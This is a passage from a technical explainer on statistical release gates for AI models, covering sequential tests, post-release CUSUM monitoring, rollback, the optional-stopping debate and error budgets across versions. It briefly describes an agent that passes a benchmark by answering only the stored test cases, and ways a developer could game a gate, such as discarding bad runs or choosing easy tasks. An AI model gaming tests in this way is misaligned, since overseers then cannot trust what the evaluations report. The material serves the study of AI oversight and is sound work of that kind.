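A developer worried about harmful runs would want to limit misses instead. Sadhuka and colleagues note that the developer can do this by swapping the hypotheses and using the same technique, but must then set the threshold using past harmful runs. With a 5% limit on misses, divided as in their experiments, the method needs at least 116 such runs. A developer is unlikely to have that many for a rare and serious harm.

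Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, examine systems that keep revising an answer until a checker approves it. Repeated checking gives wrong answers many chances to score well by luck. Their null hypothesis is that the system cannot solve the task, so a type I error is releasing an answer when the system should have abstained. Their method compares each score with those of a pool of wrong answers that also scored well. A score that beats most of this pool increases a running measure of evidence against the null hypothesis, and the system releases its current answer when that measure reaches 1/α.

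They tested the method on Python programming tasks. A small model wrote ten successive programs per task, the checker had access to 30 tests, and 70 hidden tests determined whether a program was correct. With a 10% limit on the error rate, the method released nothing on the 30 tasks that the model never solved and released an answer on 77% of the 148 tasks that the model did solve. A rule that released an answer as soon as the model's confidence seemed high gave wrong answers on 77% of the unsolved tasks. Zero errors in 30 tasks is encouraging but consistent with an error rate of up to 9.5%, just inside the limit.

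In one of their examples, a pattern-matching task, the model's programs were wrong at all ten steps but passed 97% of the visible tests every time. The money grew by about 18.5% per step and reached 5.5 by the end, short of the required 10. With four more steps like these, the method would have released a wrong program. The guarantee assumes that, whatever has happened so far, the next wrong answer is no more likely to score well than one drawn from the pool. A model that repeats the same mistake violates this assumption. Similarly, repeated runs of one task inflate the evidence in an SPRT. Cho and Sun calculate that even small violations compound with every step.

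### Stopping when an estimate is precise

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, an open-source tool from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for measuring how well an AI model performs. After each batch of trials, a Bayesian model produces a 97% credible interval, which contains the true score with 97% probability if the Bayesian model's assumptions are right. Testing stops when this interval is narrower than a chosen width, such as five percentage points, or when further trials hardly narrow it.

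In nine test settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, optstop would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials. The average score changed by 0.6 points. The savings were smaller for pass-or-fail scores than for graded ones because each pass-or-fail result carries less information. AISI's *Optimal stopping* describes a cautious way to adopt the tool, in which the evaluation runs in full while optstop records when it would have stopped.

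Rare successes are a problem for any such rule, because a long run of failures quickly produces a narrow interval near zero. When the estimated success rate falls below 1%, optstop multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the target. None of the nine settings had a success rate that low, so Pilditch tested this safeguard on artificial data with a success rate of 0.65%. The tool stopped after 120 trials and estimated 2.7% without the safeguard, but continued to 910 trials and estimated 0.8% with it.

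Neither stopping rule limits the probability of releasing a dangerous model. An interval from 0.5% to 5% is narrow enough to end the test, but it includes both the 1% deletion rate treated as safe enough in the SPRT example and the 3% rate treated as dangerous. The stabilisation rule can stop with an even wider interval. Pilditch describes the width as a target for precision, not a guarantee of accuracy. In one simulation, nominal 94% intervals contained the true value only about 80% of the time. The tool also relies on the disputed argument that the stopping rule does not affect Bayesian conclusions.

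The safeguard covers only rare successes, so a developer testing for rare failures has to score the harmful act as the "success" to get the extra protection. The optstop software also keeps the estimated rate for every task at or above 0.25%, so it cannot show that a failure rate is below 1 in 400, let alone 1 in 10,000. A developer could use optstop to measure capabilities and base the release decision on a test with a stated miss rate.

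### Monitoring after release

A model that was safe at the gate can become less safe later, for example because it gets new tools or attackers discover a new trick. The developer then needs to notice quickly if the failure rate has changed. The standard method is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954 for factory inspection.

Suppose a released model deletes files in 1 session in 5,000, and the developer wants to know quickly if the rate rises to 1 in 1,000. It reviews randomly chosen sessions and keeps a running total:

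1. Start at zero.
2. After a deletion, add ln(0.001/0.0002) = 1.609. After a clean session, subtract 0.0008.
3. If the total falls below zero, set it back to zero.
4. If the total reaches the alarm level, raise the alarm.

These are the steps of an SPRT, except that the total resets to zero whenever it would go negative, and the test never ends in a pass. Without the reset, a long good period would delay the alarm. After 100,000 normal sessions, the total would be around −48, and if the model then became dangerous, the total would take about 65,000 more sessions to reach an alarm level of 5. With the reset, it takes about 5,700.

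Two averages describe a monitor's performance. The average run length to a false alarm is the mean number of sessions before an alarm if nothing has changed. The detection delay is the mean number of sessions between a real change and the alarm. The delays in the table assume that the total is zero when the change happens.

| Alarm level | Average run length to a false alarm | Average detection delay |
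|---|---|---|
| 3 | 58,000 sessions | 3,200 sessions |
| 5 | 515,000 sessions | 5,700 sessions |
| 7 | 3.9 million sessions | 8,200 sessions |

Raising the alarm level by two makes false alarms seven to nine times rarer and adds only about 2,500 sessions to the detection delay. If the developer reviews 5,000 sessions a day, an alarm level of 5 produces a false alarm about every 100 days, and detecting the change takes just over a day.

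No alarm level prevents false alarms forever. In any block of sessions, for example 5,000, even a safe model has some small chance of making enough deletions to set off the alarm. This chance never falls below a fixed minimum, because the total is never below zero at the start of a block. The probability of having no false alarm therefore shrinks towards zero as the number of blocks grows. At level 7, a model whose rate never changes has a 38% chance of at least one false alarm within a year.

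An e-value monitor can keep the total probability of a false alarm below 5% forever, but it detects changes more slowly the longer it runs. Zhou and colleagues use a version of this method in their audits, dividing the starting money among bets that begin at different times so that some is left for a late change. The shares have to add up to one, so later bets start with less money and take longer to reach the threshold. A monitor can detect changes equally quickly for years only if occasional false alarms are allowed.

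### From alarm to rollback

The developer should decide before release what an alarm will trigger. If the developer hosts the model on its own servers, the obvious response is a rollback, which returns all users to the previous version while the team investigates. A false alarm then leaves users on the older version for some days.

The harm done by a needless rollback helps to determine the best alarm level. Suppose the product handles ten million sessions a day. The change from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 1,000 then causes 8,000 additional deletions a day. Raising the alarm from level 5 to level 7 delays the response by half a day, which allows about 3,900 more deletions, but avoids about three needless rollbacks a year. If the developer expects one real change a year, level 5 is better as long as a needless rollback does less harm than about 1,300 deletions. The developer can also use two levels,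 with a closer review at 3 and a rollback at 5 or 7.

Rollback works only if the previous version is still ready to run and does not have the same problem. If deletions increased because attackers found a new trick, the older model may be just as vulnerable. The developer would then have to block the attack or restrict the tools the model can use.

**Public weights.** Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numerical parameters needed to run the model), it cannot withdraw the copies that others have downloaded. It also does not see how people use those copies, so it has no data to monitor. If it finds a problem, it can warn users and offer a corrected version, but they don't have to install it. The test before publication therefore has to be stricter than it would be if the developer could roll the model back.

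In the example, a monitor at level 5 ends the harm after a little over a day. If people kept using a dangerous public model at the same volume for a year, the harm would be roughly 300 times as large. To keep the expected harm the same, the developer would have to cut the tolerated miss rate from 5% to about 0.017%. In the betting test, this raises the required e-value from 20 to 6,000, but the number of clean tasks needed rises only from 36 to 103, because the money grows exponentially.

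Test tasks are harder to make representative when a model's weights are public, because users can retrain the model and remove its safeguards. A developer can first offer the model as a hosted service and publish the weights only after a period of monitoring. The monitoring would reveal problems in ordinary use, but not those that arise after others modify the model.

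## Whether the stopping rule should matter at all

Under alpha spending, a team that plans five looks at its results must meet stricter limits than a team that plans one, even if both end up with identical data. Many Bayesian statisticians, who express uncertainty as probabilities and update them as data arrive, reject this because they think the reason for stopping does not change the evidence in the data. The optstop tool relies on their argument.

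In the standard example, a model passes 9 tasks and fails 3. One tester planned to run 12 tasks, while another planned to stop at the third failure, which happened to come at task 12. Both test the null hypothesis that the model passes half of all tasks against the alternative that it passes more.

The two plans allow different results, so they give different p-values. The first tester adds up the chances of 9, 10, 11 and 12 passes in 12 tasks, which gives 299/4,096, or 7.3%. The second tester could have seen any number of passes before the third failure. That failure comes at task 12 or later if the first 11 tasks include at most two failures, which has a probability of 67/2,048, or 3.3%. At the 5% level, only the second tester can reject the null hypothesis.

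The likelihoods do not differ in this way. If the model passes each task with probability θ, the probability of the data is

220 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ for the plan of 12 tasks

55 × θ⁹(1 − θ)³ for the plan of three failures

220 and 55 are the numbers of possible orders of the results under each plan. They do not depend on θ, so they cancel when a tester compares two pass rates. For both testers, the data are 4.8 times as probable at a pass rate of 75% as at 50%.

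### The likelihood principle

Berger and Wolpert (1988), in *The Likelihood Principle*, defend the general rule behind this example. The likelihood function gives the probability of the observed data for every possible value of the unknown quantity. According to the likelihood principle, this function contains all the information an experiment provides about that quantity, and two experiments with proportional likelihood functions provide the same information. On this view, results that did not occur are irrelevant, so p-values and error rates cannot measure the evidence in a particular set of data.

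The stopping rule doesn't affect a Bayesian's conclusions about the failure rate if the decision to stop depends only on the results so far. In that case, the rule multiplies the likelihood by a factor that is the same for every possible failure rate. This factor cancels when the Bayesian combines the likelihood with a prior, the probabilities assigned before seeing the data. *Robust Bayesianism and Likelihoodism* (2020) extends the argument to Bayesians who use a range of priors instead of one.

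In the file-deletion example, suppose a model makes one deletion in 46 tasks. If the team planned 46 tasks, the test's miss rate is 4.8%. If the team planned 29 and extended the test after the deletion, the miss rate is 7.2%. A likelihood theorist considers the evidence equally strong in both cases, because under either plan the data are 9.2 times as probable from a model that deletes files in 2% of tasks as from one that does so in 10%.

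The most intuitive argument for the principle is that a tester's intentions are not evidence about the thing tested. Berger and Wolpert illustrate it with a scientist who has 100 observations and a z-score of 2.0, which is significant at the 5% level. A statistician asks what the scientist would have done without a significant result. The scientist would have collected another 100 observations, so the plan has two looks, the threshold rises to 2.18, and the result no longer counts as significant. The scientist collects the second batch and gets a z-score of 2.2, which is above the threshold. But the scientist would have collected a third batch if a grant had been renewed, so the significance of the existing data now depends on a funding decision.

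Allan Birnbaum gave a more formal argument in 1962. It uses two premises that many critics of the principle also find plausible. Applied to the 12 tasks, it runs as follows:

1. Suppose a coin toss decides which of the two plans the tester follows. Once the coin has landed, only the plan actually carried out matters. (Similarly, if a coin toss sends a sample to a laboratory in California, nobody interprets the result by considering what a laboratory in New York might have found.)
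2. In this combined experiment, "12 tasks planned, 9 passes" is always four times as probable as "three failures planned, 9 passes", because 220 is four times 55. This ratio is the same for every pass rate, so knowing which of the two happened reveals nothing about the pass rate. They are therefore equally good evidence.
3. It follows that the two plans, carried out separately, also give the same evidence when they produce these data.

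Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject one of the premises or the way Birnbaum combined them. Berger and Wolpert report that Birnbaum eventually came close to rejecting the principle himself, and that George Barnard, who first proposed ignoring the stopping rule, came to support only a limited version of the principle.

### Sampling to a foregone conclusion

The classic exchange took place at a London seminar, published as *The Foundations of Statistical Inference* (Savage, Bartlett and colleagues, 1962). Armitage agreed that likelihood ratios do not depend on the stopping rule but thought this counted against them. He warned that if an investigator deliberately stops once the data are far enough from a hypothesis, "Thou shalt be misled if thou dost not know that".

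With unlimited looks at the data, a persistent investigator can always reach a statistically significant result, even when there is no effect. Suppose someone measures a quantity whose true value is zero and stops only when the average is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. The usual 95% interval around the average will then exclude the true value every time. Statisticians call this sampling to a foregone conclusion.

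Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of science, calls her approach error statistics because it judges evidence by how often the method behind it would mislead. In *U-Phil: Blogging the Likelihood Principle* (2012), she compares a study with a planned sample of 169 to one that was to continue until it reached 1.96 standard errors and happened to do so at observation 169. Their likelihoods are proportional, but in *Error statistics doesn’t blame for possible future crimes of QRPs (ii)* (2025), Mayo explains that the second study's significance level is the chance of a nominally significant result at any look up to the point where it stopped. With 169 looks, that chance is roughly 40%, not 5%. Because the study was so likely to reach nominal significance even if the null hypothesis were true, its result is poor evidence against that hypothesis.

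Estimates can mislead in the same way. Suppose a tester stops after one task if the model passes it and otherwise runs a second. For a model that passes half of all tasks, the average reported pass rate is 62.5%. Berger and Wolpert accept the arithmetic but deny that an estimate from one set of data should be judged by whether it would be right on average over imaginary repetitions.

Optional stopping mainly inflates modest evidence, such as an average 1.96 standard errors from zero, so the most dramatic examples are less troubling than they seem. Lauritzen, in *Discussion of Papers on the Foundation of Statistical Science*, imagines a "manipulating scientist" who keeps collecting data until the average is more than 10 standard errors from zero and gets there at observation 100. This rule is certain to succeed eventually, but if the true value is zero, the chance of success within 100 observations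 is below 1 in 10²⁰. The result is therefore overwhelming evidence by Mayo's standard too.

Barnard had originally argued that those who judge an experiment cannot see the experimenter's intention. At the seminar, he restricted the principle to comparisons between fully specified hypotheses. He said the stopping rule does matter when a researcher has only one hypothesis and wants to know whether the data fit it. He gave the example of someone who tests for extrasensory perception until the result is significant at one in ten thousand. In that case, he said, one should look at how long it took, and a long wait makes the evidence very weak. Leonard Savage, the leading Bayesian at the seminar, was surprised. He had learned the principle from Barnard in 1952 and had first thought it a scandal, but now he could "scarcely believe that some people resist an idea so patently right".

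### The limit on misleading evidence

Armitage asked whether a persistent investigator could mislead a Bayesian in the same way. Savage replied that this was as impossible as a perpetual-motion machine, and he gave an example. An urn contains either three red balls and one black or three black and one red. Suppose an investigator wants to prove that the urn is mostly red, and draws balls with replacement until the likelihood ratio in favour of "mostly red" is above 10. Each red ball triples the ratio and each black ball divides it by three, so the investigator must draw three more red balls than black. If the urn is in fact mostly black, the chance of ever reaching that lead is only 1 in 27.

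By Ville's inequality, the chance that a likelihood ratio ever reaches k in favour of a false hypothesis is at most 1/k. E-values rely on the same bound, which makes them acceptable to many people on both sides of the debate over whether the stopping rule should matter.

Mayo's example does not contradict the limit, because 1.96 standard errors is weak evidence in a large sample. If a Bayesian gives even odds to the true mean being exactly zero and to it coming from a normal distribution with the same standard deviation as the observations, 1, then after 169 observations, an average 1.96 standard errors from zero is about twice as probable under the first hypothesis. A result that would lead an ordinary test to reject a mean of zero at the 5% level therefore slightly supports it. For the odds to reach 10 to 1 against zero, the average would have to be 3.1 standard errors away, and this distance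 grows with the sample size.

David Cox objected at the seminar that this answers a different question. The prior in such a calculation gives very little probability to nonzero values close to zero, so it partly prejudges whether a small effect exists. Savage conceded that simple priors often misrepresent what people believe, but denied that this was a reason to use a method that conflicts with every possible prior.

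The guarantee is also weaker when a hypothesis covers many values. Savage considered someone trying to convince a Bayesian that a negative quantity is positive. The chance of raising the odds tenfold is at most one in ten, but that limit applies to the average chance over all the negative values, weighted by the prior. If the true value is just below zero, the attempt is almost sure to succeed. Savage found this acceptable because the Bayesian had been confident from the start that the value was not so close to zero. An error statistician wants the limit to hold for each value separately. For a release gate, this means it must hold even for a model just over the danger threshold, which is the hardest kind to catch.

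### Priors that break the guarantee

The average exists only if the prior is proper, meaning that its total probability is 1. Bayesians who want to seem neutral often use improper priors, such as one that treats every real number as equally likely. With that prior, the Bayesian 95% interval for a mean is the same as the ordinary confidence interval, so Armitage's investigator is certain to get an interval that excludes zero eventually. Berger and Wolpert reply that values near the measured average are still far more plausible than zero, unless there was some special reason to expect zero. In that case, the Bayesian should have given zero a positive probability.

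A similar problem arises in the foundations of probability. *When Several Bayesians Agree that There will be no Reasoning to a Foregone Conclusion* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1996) gives conditions under which no Bayesian can design an experiment that is certain to lower the probability of a hypothesis. This is basically because the average of the possible later probabilities equals the present one, so they cannot all be lower. This averaging normally relies on countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities add up to the probability that one of them occurs. Some Bayesians, following Bruno de Finetti, require this only for finitely many possibilities, so they can allow a random whole number for which every value has probability zero. Suppose someone draws two such numbers independently. Whichever one a Bayesian sees first, the other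 is almost certain to be larger, because only finitely many numbers are smaller. The Bayesian therefore knows before seeing either number that the evidence will favor the other one being larger.

Failure rates lie between 0 and 1, so a tester can easily choose a proper prior for them. But some standard priors still depend on the stopping rule. Harold Jeffreys proposed a way to derive a neutral prior from the design of the experiment. For the 12 tasks at the start of this section, his method gives an estimated failure rate of 26.9% if the tester planned 12 tasks and 24.0% if the tester planned to stop at the third failure. A Bayesian who uses this method therefore violates the likelihood principle.

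*Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* (De Heide and Grünwald, 2017) examines how such default priors perform in simulations. An earlier study by Jeffrey Rouder drew the true effect from the prior in each run and stopped when the odds reached 10 to 1 or after 25 observations. The odds were still correct, since among runs that ended with odds of 10 to 1, the favoured hypothesis was true about ten times as often as the other.

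De Heide and Grünwald got the same result with a widely used default test. They then repeated the simulation with the effect fixed at one plausible value. The reported odds were still approximately right with a fixed sample size, but with optional stopping they were clearly too high in runs that stopped early. They argue that the second simulation is more realistic, since few people believe the default priors they use. For example, one popular prior implies a probability of more than 1 in 20 that a new fertiliser will add six metres to maize that normally grows to two.

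Some statisticians conclude that only Bayesians whose priors closely match their real beliefs can ignore the stopping rule entirely. For others, optional stopping makes the result more sensitive to the choice of prior. Default tests can still limit the type I error under optional stopping if the null hypothesis is a single exact value. The hypothesis "The model deletes files in at least 10% of tasks" doesn't meet that condition because it covers a range of values.

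### A gate run by a developer that wants to pass it

Most of the dispute over stopping rules disappears if a developer publishes every task and result in order, and an outside reviewer compares two exact deletion rates, 10% for a dangerous system and 2% for a safe one. Everyone then calculates the same likelihood ratio, and requiring a ratio of 20 in favour of safety limits the chance of passing a dangerous system to 5%, as in the betting test. The reviewer does not need to know what the developer would have done if the results had been different.

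The reviewer may still want to discourage some stopping rules. *Differences Among Noninformative Stopping Rules Are Often Relevant to Bayesian Decisions* (Gandenberger, 2017) compares two drug company scientists. One stops as soon as the results look good enough for approval, and the other fixes the sample size in advance. If both report the same data, a Bayesian regulator should draw the same conclusion about the drug. But the regulator's policy influences how scientists run later trials, which can justify demanding stronger evidence from the scientist who stops when the results look good.

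The effect can be large. Suppose half of all submitted models are dangerous, and the reviewer considers releasing a dangerous model 20 times as bad as releasing a safe one is good. Release then becomes worthwhile at a likelihood ratio of 20. The table shows the outcomes per 100 safe and 100 dangerous models if the reviewer accepts that ratio from everyone.

| Developer's plan | Safe models released | Dangerous models released | Net benefit, in safe releases |
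|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 89 tasks | 74 | 0.5 | 64 |
| Stop as soon as the ratio reaches 20, with at most 135 tasks | 97 | 4.6 | 5 |

The developer who stops at will releases more safe models, but almost all the benefit is lost because this developer always stops with barely sufficient evidence. The reviewer could require a ratio of 200 from such developers, which would limit dangerous releases to 0.5 per 100 and take at least 63 clean tasks instead of 36. Gandenberger assumes that the regulator announces the requirement in advance and is bound by it. Otherwise, a developer could submit a ratio of 20, and the regulator would have no reason to refuse that model.

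**Undisclosed results.** Suppose the developer runs 30 tasks with two deletions, discards those results, and then runs 36 tasks without a deletion. The 36 clean tasks alone give a ratio of 21, while all 66 give only 9.3. If the developer can discard any bad start, even a model that deletes files in 10% of tasks is again certain to pass eventually, because at some point it will complete 36 in a row without a deletion. On average this takes only about 430 tasks.

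Bayesians and error statisticians agree that a report of only selected data is misleading, because the likelihood principle applies to all the data. Even the suspicion of hidden data can make the stopping rule relevant to a Bayesian. In Gandenberger's example, a regulator suspects that a scientist would choose a self-serving stopping rule only after an unfavourable pilot study, so the choice of rule is evidence about the drug.

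A developer can report every result and still choose easy tasks. If a model deletes files in 10% of tasks in real use, but half of the test tasks are ones where it never does so and the rest resemble real use, its deletion rate in the test is 5%. The chance of 36 tasks in a row without a deletion then rises from 2.3% to 16%. The likelihood is correct for the deletion rate in the test, but that differs from the rate in real use. A reviewer has to know how the developer selected the tasks to notice this.

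The developer could also choose a prior in which a dangerous model is equally likely to have any deletion rate from 10% to 100%. This seemingly neutral prior implies an average deletion rate of 55% for dangerous models, which would be very easy to detect. Nine clean tasks are then enough for a ratio of more than 20 in favour of a 2% model. Averaged over the prior, the chance of a miss stays below 5%, within Savage's limit. But a model that deletes files in exactly 10% of tasks has a 39% chance of completing nine clean tasks. The reviewer can prevent this by calculating the ratio against the 10% model alone, which brings the requirement back to 36 clean tasks.

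## How errors add up over many gates and many versions

How often a developer will release a dangerous model depends on both the error rates of each gate and how errors combine across many release decisions. Errors combine differently when one model must pass several gates, when many versions each face a gate, and when one model gets repeated attempts at the same gate.

### One model, several gates

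If a model has to pass k gates, a dangerous model gets through only if every gate misses it, but a single false alarm is enough to hold back a safe one. If the outcomes at different gates are independent,

combined miss rate = βᵏ

combined false-alarm rate = 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

If four gates each miss 20% of dangerous models, only 0.16% of those models pass all four. If each gate also has a 5% false-alarm rate, the four together hold back 18.5% of safe models. To bring that down to 5%, the developer would have to cut each gate's false-alarm rate to about 1.3%.

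*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) uses the same multiplication to explain the appeal of defence in depth, or several layers of protection in case some fail. If five safety techniques each fail 1% of the time, independently of one another, all five fail together only once in ten billion cases.

Miss rates multiply only if every gate tests for the same danger. Suppose one gate tests for file deletion, another for deception, a third for hacking ability and a fourth for help with biological weapons. A model that is dangerous in only one of these ways has to get past only one gate, so the miss rate is 20%, not 0.16%. The false-alarm rate is still 18.5%.

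A developer that wants a miss rate of at most 5% for each danger can therefore allow 5% at each gate, without dividing the 5% among the gates. Sun and colleagues use this argument in their method for checking new versions of data-analysis agents. A version must pass in every simulated scenario, so a bad version is accepted only if it passes in the scenario where it is bad.

### Shared causes of misses

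Gates that test for the same danger can also miss the same model for the same reason. For example, one AI grader might read the logs at all four gates and fail to notice deletions that a model carries out through a script. Suppose a flaw like this gets 5% of dangerous models past every gate, and each gate on its own still misses 20%. The gates must then miss 15.8% of the remaining models, and the combined miss rate is

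5% + 95% × 0.158⁴ = 5.1%

| Number of gates | Miss rate, independent gates | Miss rate, shared flaw | False-alarm rate, independent gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| 2 | 4% | 7.4% | 9.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.1% | 18.5% |
| 8 | 0.0003% | 5.0% | 33.7% |

With the shared flaw, going from four gates to eight hardly reduces misses but nearly doubles false alarms. Measuring each gate separately does not reveal the flaw, because each gate misses 20% of dangerous models with or without it. The developer would have to run two gates on the same dangerous models and count how many pass both. The expected share is 7.4% with the flaw and 4% if the gates' errors are independent. Telling these apart reliably would take roughly 250 different dangerous models, far more than any developer is likely to have.

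In a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, independently written versions of one program failed on the same inputs more often than chance would explain. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a replication that also found substantial shared failure, this time among 48 versions of the original program written by five AI coding agents using 23 models and three programming languages. The paper cites evidence that the errors of different models become more correlated as the models become more capable, and that AI judges favour models that resemble them. Using a different AI grader at each gate may therefore help less than developers hope.

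Shared causes have the opposite effect on false alarms. If the same harmless quirk sets off all four gates, the combined false-alarm rate is closer to 5% than to 18.5%.

### Many versions, one gate each

When n dangerous versions each face one gate, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − (1 − β)ⁿ

With a miss rate of 5%, this gives 64% for 20 dangerous versions, provided the results are independent.

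| Number of dangerous versions | At least one miss, β = 5% | β = 1% | β = 0.25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.25% |
| 5 | 23% | 4.9% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 64% | 18% | 4.9% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 63% | 22% |

The same formula applies to false alarms over safe versions, with α in place of β. If the false-alarm rate is 5% per version, a developer has a 64% chance of holding back at least one of 20 safe versions.

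Only dangerous versions can produce a miss. If each of 20 versions has a one-in-ten chance of being dangerous, the chance of at least one miss is 9.5%. But the developer does not know how likely each version is to be dangerous, and that likelihood may rise as models become more capable.

Successive versions often share training data and methods, so their results may not be independent. In the extreme case, a single blind spot determines whether the gate misses all 20 dangerous versions or none. The chance of any miss is then only 5%, but a miss means the developer releases all 20. The expected number of misses is one whether or not the results are independent.

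Shared flaws increase the risk even more when many versions each face several gates. If 20 dangerous versions each face four independent gates, the chance that at least one gets through all of them is 3.2%. With the shared flaw, the chance is about 65%, roughly the same as with a single gate that misses 5% of dangerous versions.

### Retesting until the model passes

If a developer retests a dangerous model with new tasks until it passes, the model has several chances to pass by luck. With a miss rate of 5% per test, the chance of a pass within five independent attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. False alarms become rarer, since a safe model is blocked only if it fails every attempt.

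Retesting is wasteful if the developer ignores the results of earlier attempts. Suppose the developer gives each model up to five attempts at the 29-task test that allows no deletions. That takes up to 145 tasks, and a single planned test of that size could allow eight deletions.

| Testing plan | Misses for a model at 10% | False alarms for a model at 2% |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, 29 tasks | 4.7% | 44% |
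| Up to five attempts, 29 tasks each | 21% | 1.7% |
| One test, 145 tasks | 4.0% | 0.3% |

The single test is better on both counts because it uses all the data. A developer that can't plan the total in advance can get a similar benefit by continuing the same e-value after a disappointing start instead of resetting it to 1.

A repaired model counts as a new version, so testing it again is reasonable, but the new test adds another chance of a miss. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for AI systems that modify themselves. The method counts every attempt, including failed and interrupted ones, and restarting does not reset the count.

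Reusing the same tasks is even riskier. Sun and colleagues give the extreme example of an agent that answers every stored test case correctly and is wrong on all other data. In 20% of runs in one of their experiments, a fixed benchmark let through at least one version with an excessive error rate.

Their method generates new test data for each version. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) instead offers a method for developers who have to reuse a test set. Developers see only whether each version passed or failed, which limits what they can learn from the test. Ten attempts can produce only 1,024 sequences of passes and failures. The method divides its error budget among all possible sequences, so its guarantee holds whichever one occurs.

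### Dividing a fixed error budget among versions

A developer can also start from the total risk it will tolerate and work backwards. The familywise error rate is the probability of at least one type I error in a series of tests. If the null hypothesis is "dangerous", as in the rest of this section, a type I error is a miss.

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their separate chances, whether or not the events are independent. So if the miss rates allowed at successive gates add up to 5%, the chance of at least one miss is at most 5%. Wu and colleagues prove that this still holds if earlier results influence which versions the developer proposes next, as long as each test is valid given everything that happened before it.

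The easiest way to divide the 5% budget is equally. For 20 versions, this allows a miss rate of 0.25% each, or 0.26% if the results are independent, since 1 − 0.95^(1/20) ≈ 0.26%.

The stricter limit requires either accepting more false alarms or running more tasks. The 89-task test described earlier allows four deletions and has a false-alarm rate of about 3%. To reach a 0.25% miss rate with the same 89 tasks, the developer must allow only one deletion, which raises the false-alarm rate to 53%. Using 162 tasks and allowing six deletions achieves the same miss rate with a false-alarm rate below 5%. So cutting the miss rate to a twentieth takes less than twice as many tasks.

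Equal division works only if the developer knows the maximum number of versions in advance. Otherwise it can use a decreasing series that never adds up to more than the budget. One option, which Wu and colleagues suggest, allows version k a miss rate of

5% / [k(k + 1)]

The total stays within 5% because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), so all but the first and last terms cancel. The table applies this series to the betting test. The last column is for a model that deletes files in 2% of tasks.

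| Version | Miss rate allowed | e-value needed | Tasks needed with no deletions | Average tasks for a safe model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 40 | 44 | about 70 |
| 2 | 0.83% | 120 | 57 | about 90 |
| 10 | 0.045% | 2,200 | 91 | about 150 |
| 20 | 0.012% | 8,400 | 107 | about 180 |
| 100 | 0.0005% | 202,000 | 144 | about 240 |
| 1,000 | 0.000005% | 20 million | 198 | about 330 |

As in the public-weights example, the amount of testing grows much more slowly than the required e-value. Miss rates as low as those in the last rows hold only if the tasks are perfectly representative, so in practice other sources of error would dominate.

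If a version goes through a staged rollout, its share of the budget is the amount that alpha spending then divides among the looks.

Sun and colleagues tested a similar series, in which the budget shrinks with the square of the version number. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5.5 repeatedly updated an agent that decides whether a company should launch a new product feature. The agent was supposed to launch useless features at most 5% of the time. Without checks on the updates, this rate reached 18% in the worst case. With the error budget, no deployed version exceeded 4.5%, and the agent kept 96% of the power it could have had if it had known which updates were valid. In one run, Claude proposed checking the data every day, which would have raised the error rate to 17%. After the test rejected this update, Claude devised a rule that allowed early launches only for very small p-values and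 adjusted the threshold for the last day.

Other methods save error budget on tests with clear results. One is ADDIS-Spending, which Tian and Ramdas developed in *Online control of the familywise error rate* (2019). The next version gets a smaller share of the budget only if the current version's p-value falls in a middle range, such as 0.25 to 0.5. With that range, every share is a quarter of the size it would otherwise be. *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (Yao, Robertson and Jaki, 2026) describes this method and extends it to clinical trials with interim analyses, where tests of different treatments overlap. A treatment still being tested uses up a place in the series of shares until there is a decision on it. The guarantee requires independent results, and results may not be independent when treatments share a control group or AI models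 are closely related.

### How a budget runs dry

What remains of a fixed error budget can become too small to be useful, a problem statisticians call alpha-death. If the developer in the last table limits every test to 135 tasks, a model can earn an e-value of at most about 98,000, even with a perfect record. From the 70th version on, the series requires more than that, so no model can pass, however safe it is.

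Well before that point, the gate rejects most good versions unless the developer tests more. Wu and colleagues calculated that, with at most 512 observations, their test would detect a modest improvement 28.7% of the time at an error level of 5%, but only 4.6% of the time at the level allowed for the tenth attempt. At that stricter level and with the same cap on observations, no test could detect it more than 14.6% of the time. By their sample-size formula, the tenth attempt needs about 1.8 times as many observations as a single test at the 5% level to have an 80% chance of detecting the same improvement.

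Their experiments also give reasons to doubt that an error budget for the whole series is always worthwhile. In one, a program repeatedly adjusted the settings of a numerical method. When it accepted changes after a brief check, 76.5% of runs included at least one useless or harmful change. With the error budget, none of 2,000 runs did, but testing took 8.9 times as many evaluations. Testing each change at a flat 5% level also produced no errors and took slightly fewer evaluations than the budget. In simulated series of updates, the budget reduced the share of runs with an error from between 3% and 4% to below 0.3%. Nearly all the errors it prevented were changes that made no difference, and final performance was worse because the system also rejected more good changes.

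Medical researchers face the same problem in platform trials, which add new treatments over time. In *Online multiple hypothesis testing*, Robertson, Wason and Ramdas (2022) applied several methods to STAMPEDE, a prostate cancer trial that had reported results for seven treatments, assuming an overall error level of 5% and a maximum of 20 treatments. Three of the seven treatments had p-values below 5%, but only one, with a p-value of 0.1%, would have passed the 0.25% threshold that comes from dividing the 5% equally among 20 treatments.

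A developer whose error budget has run out can stop releasing new versions, as in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026), where an agent with no budget left stays as it is. The developer can also pay for larger tests or start a new budget. A new 5% budget every year keeps releases going, but over ten years the chance of at least one miss can reach 40%. According to *The Online Closure Principle* (2022), some methods for updating machine-learning algorithms limit the error only within a moving time window. Old tests eventually stop using up budget, but these methods do not limit the risk over the whole series either.

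### Earning budget through approvals

Alpha-investing, which Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced in 2008, lets a developer regain part of the error budget. Each test uses some of the budget, and each rejection of the null hypothesis, which here means approving a version, adds to it. In *Alpha-Investing*, Foster and Stine limit the expected number of wrong rejections relative to the expected number of all rejections, instead of limiting the chance of making even one error.

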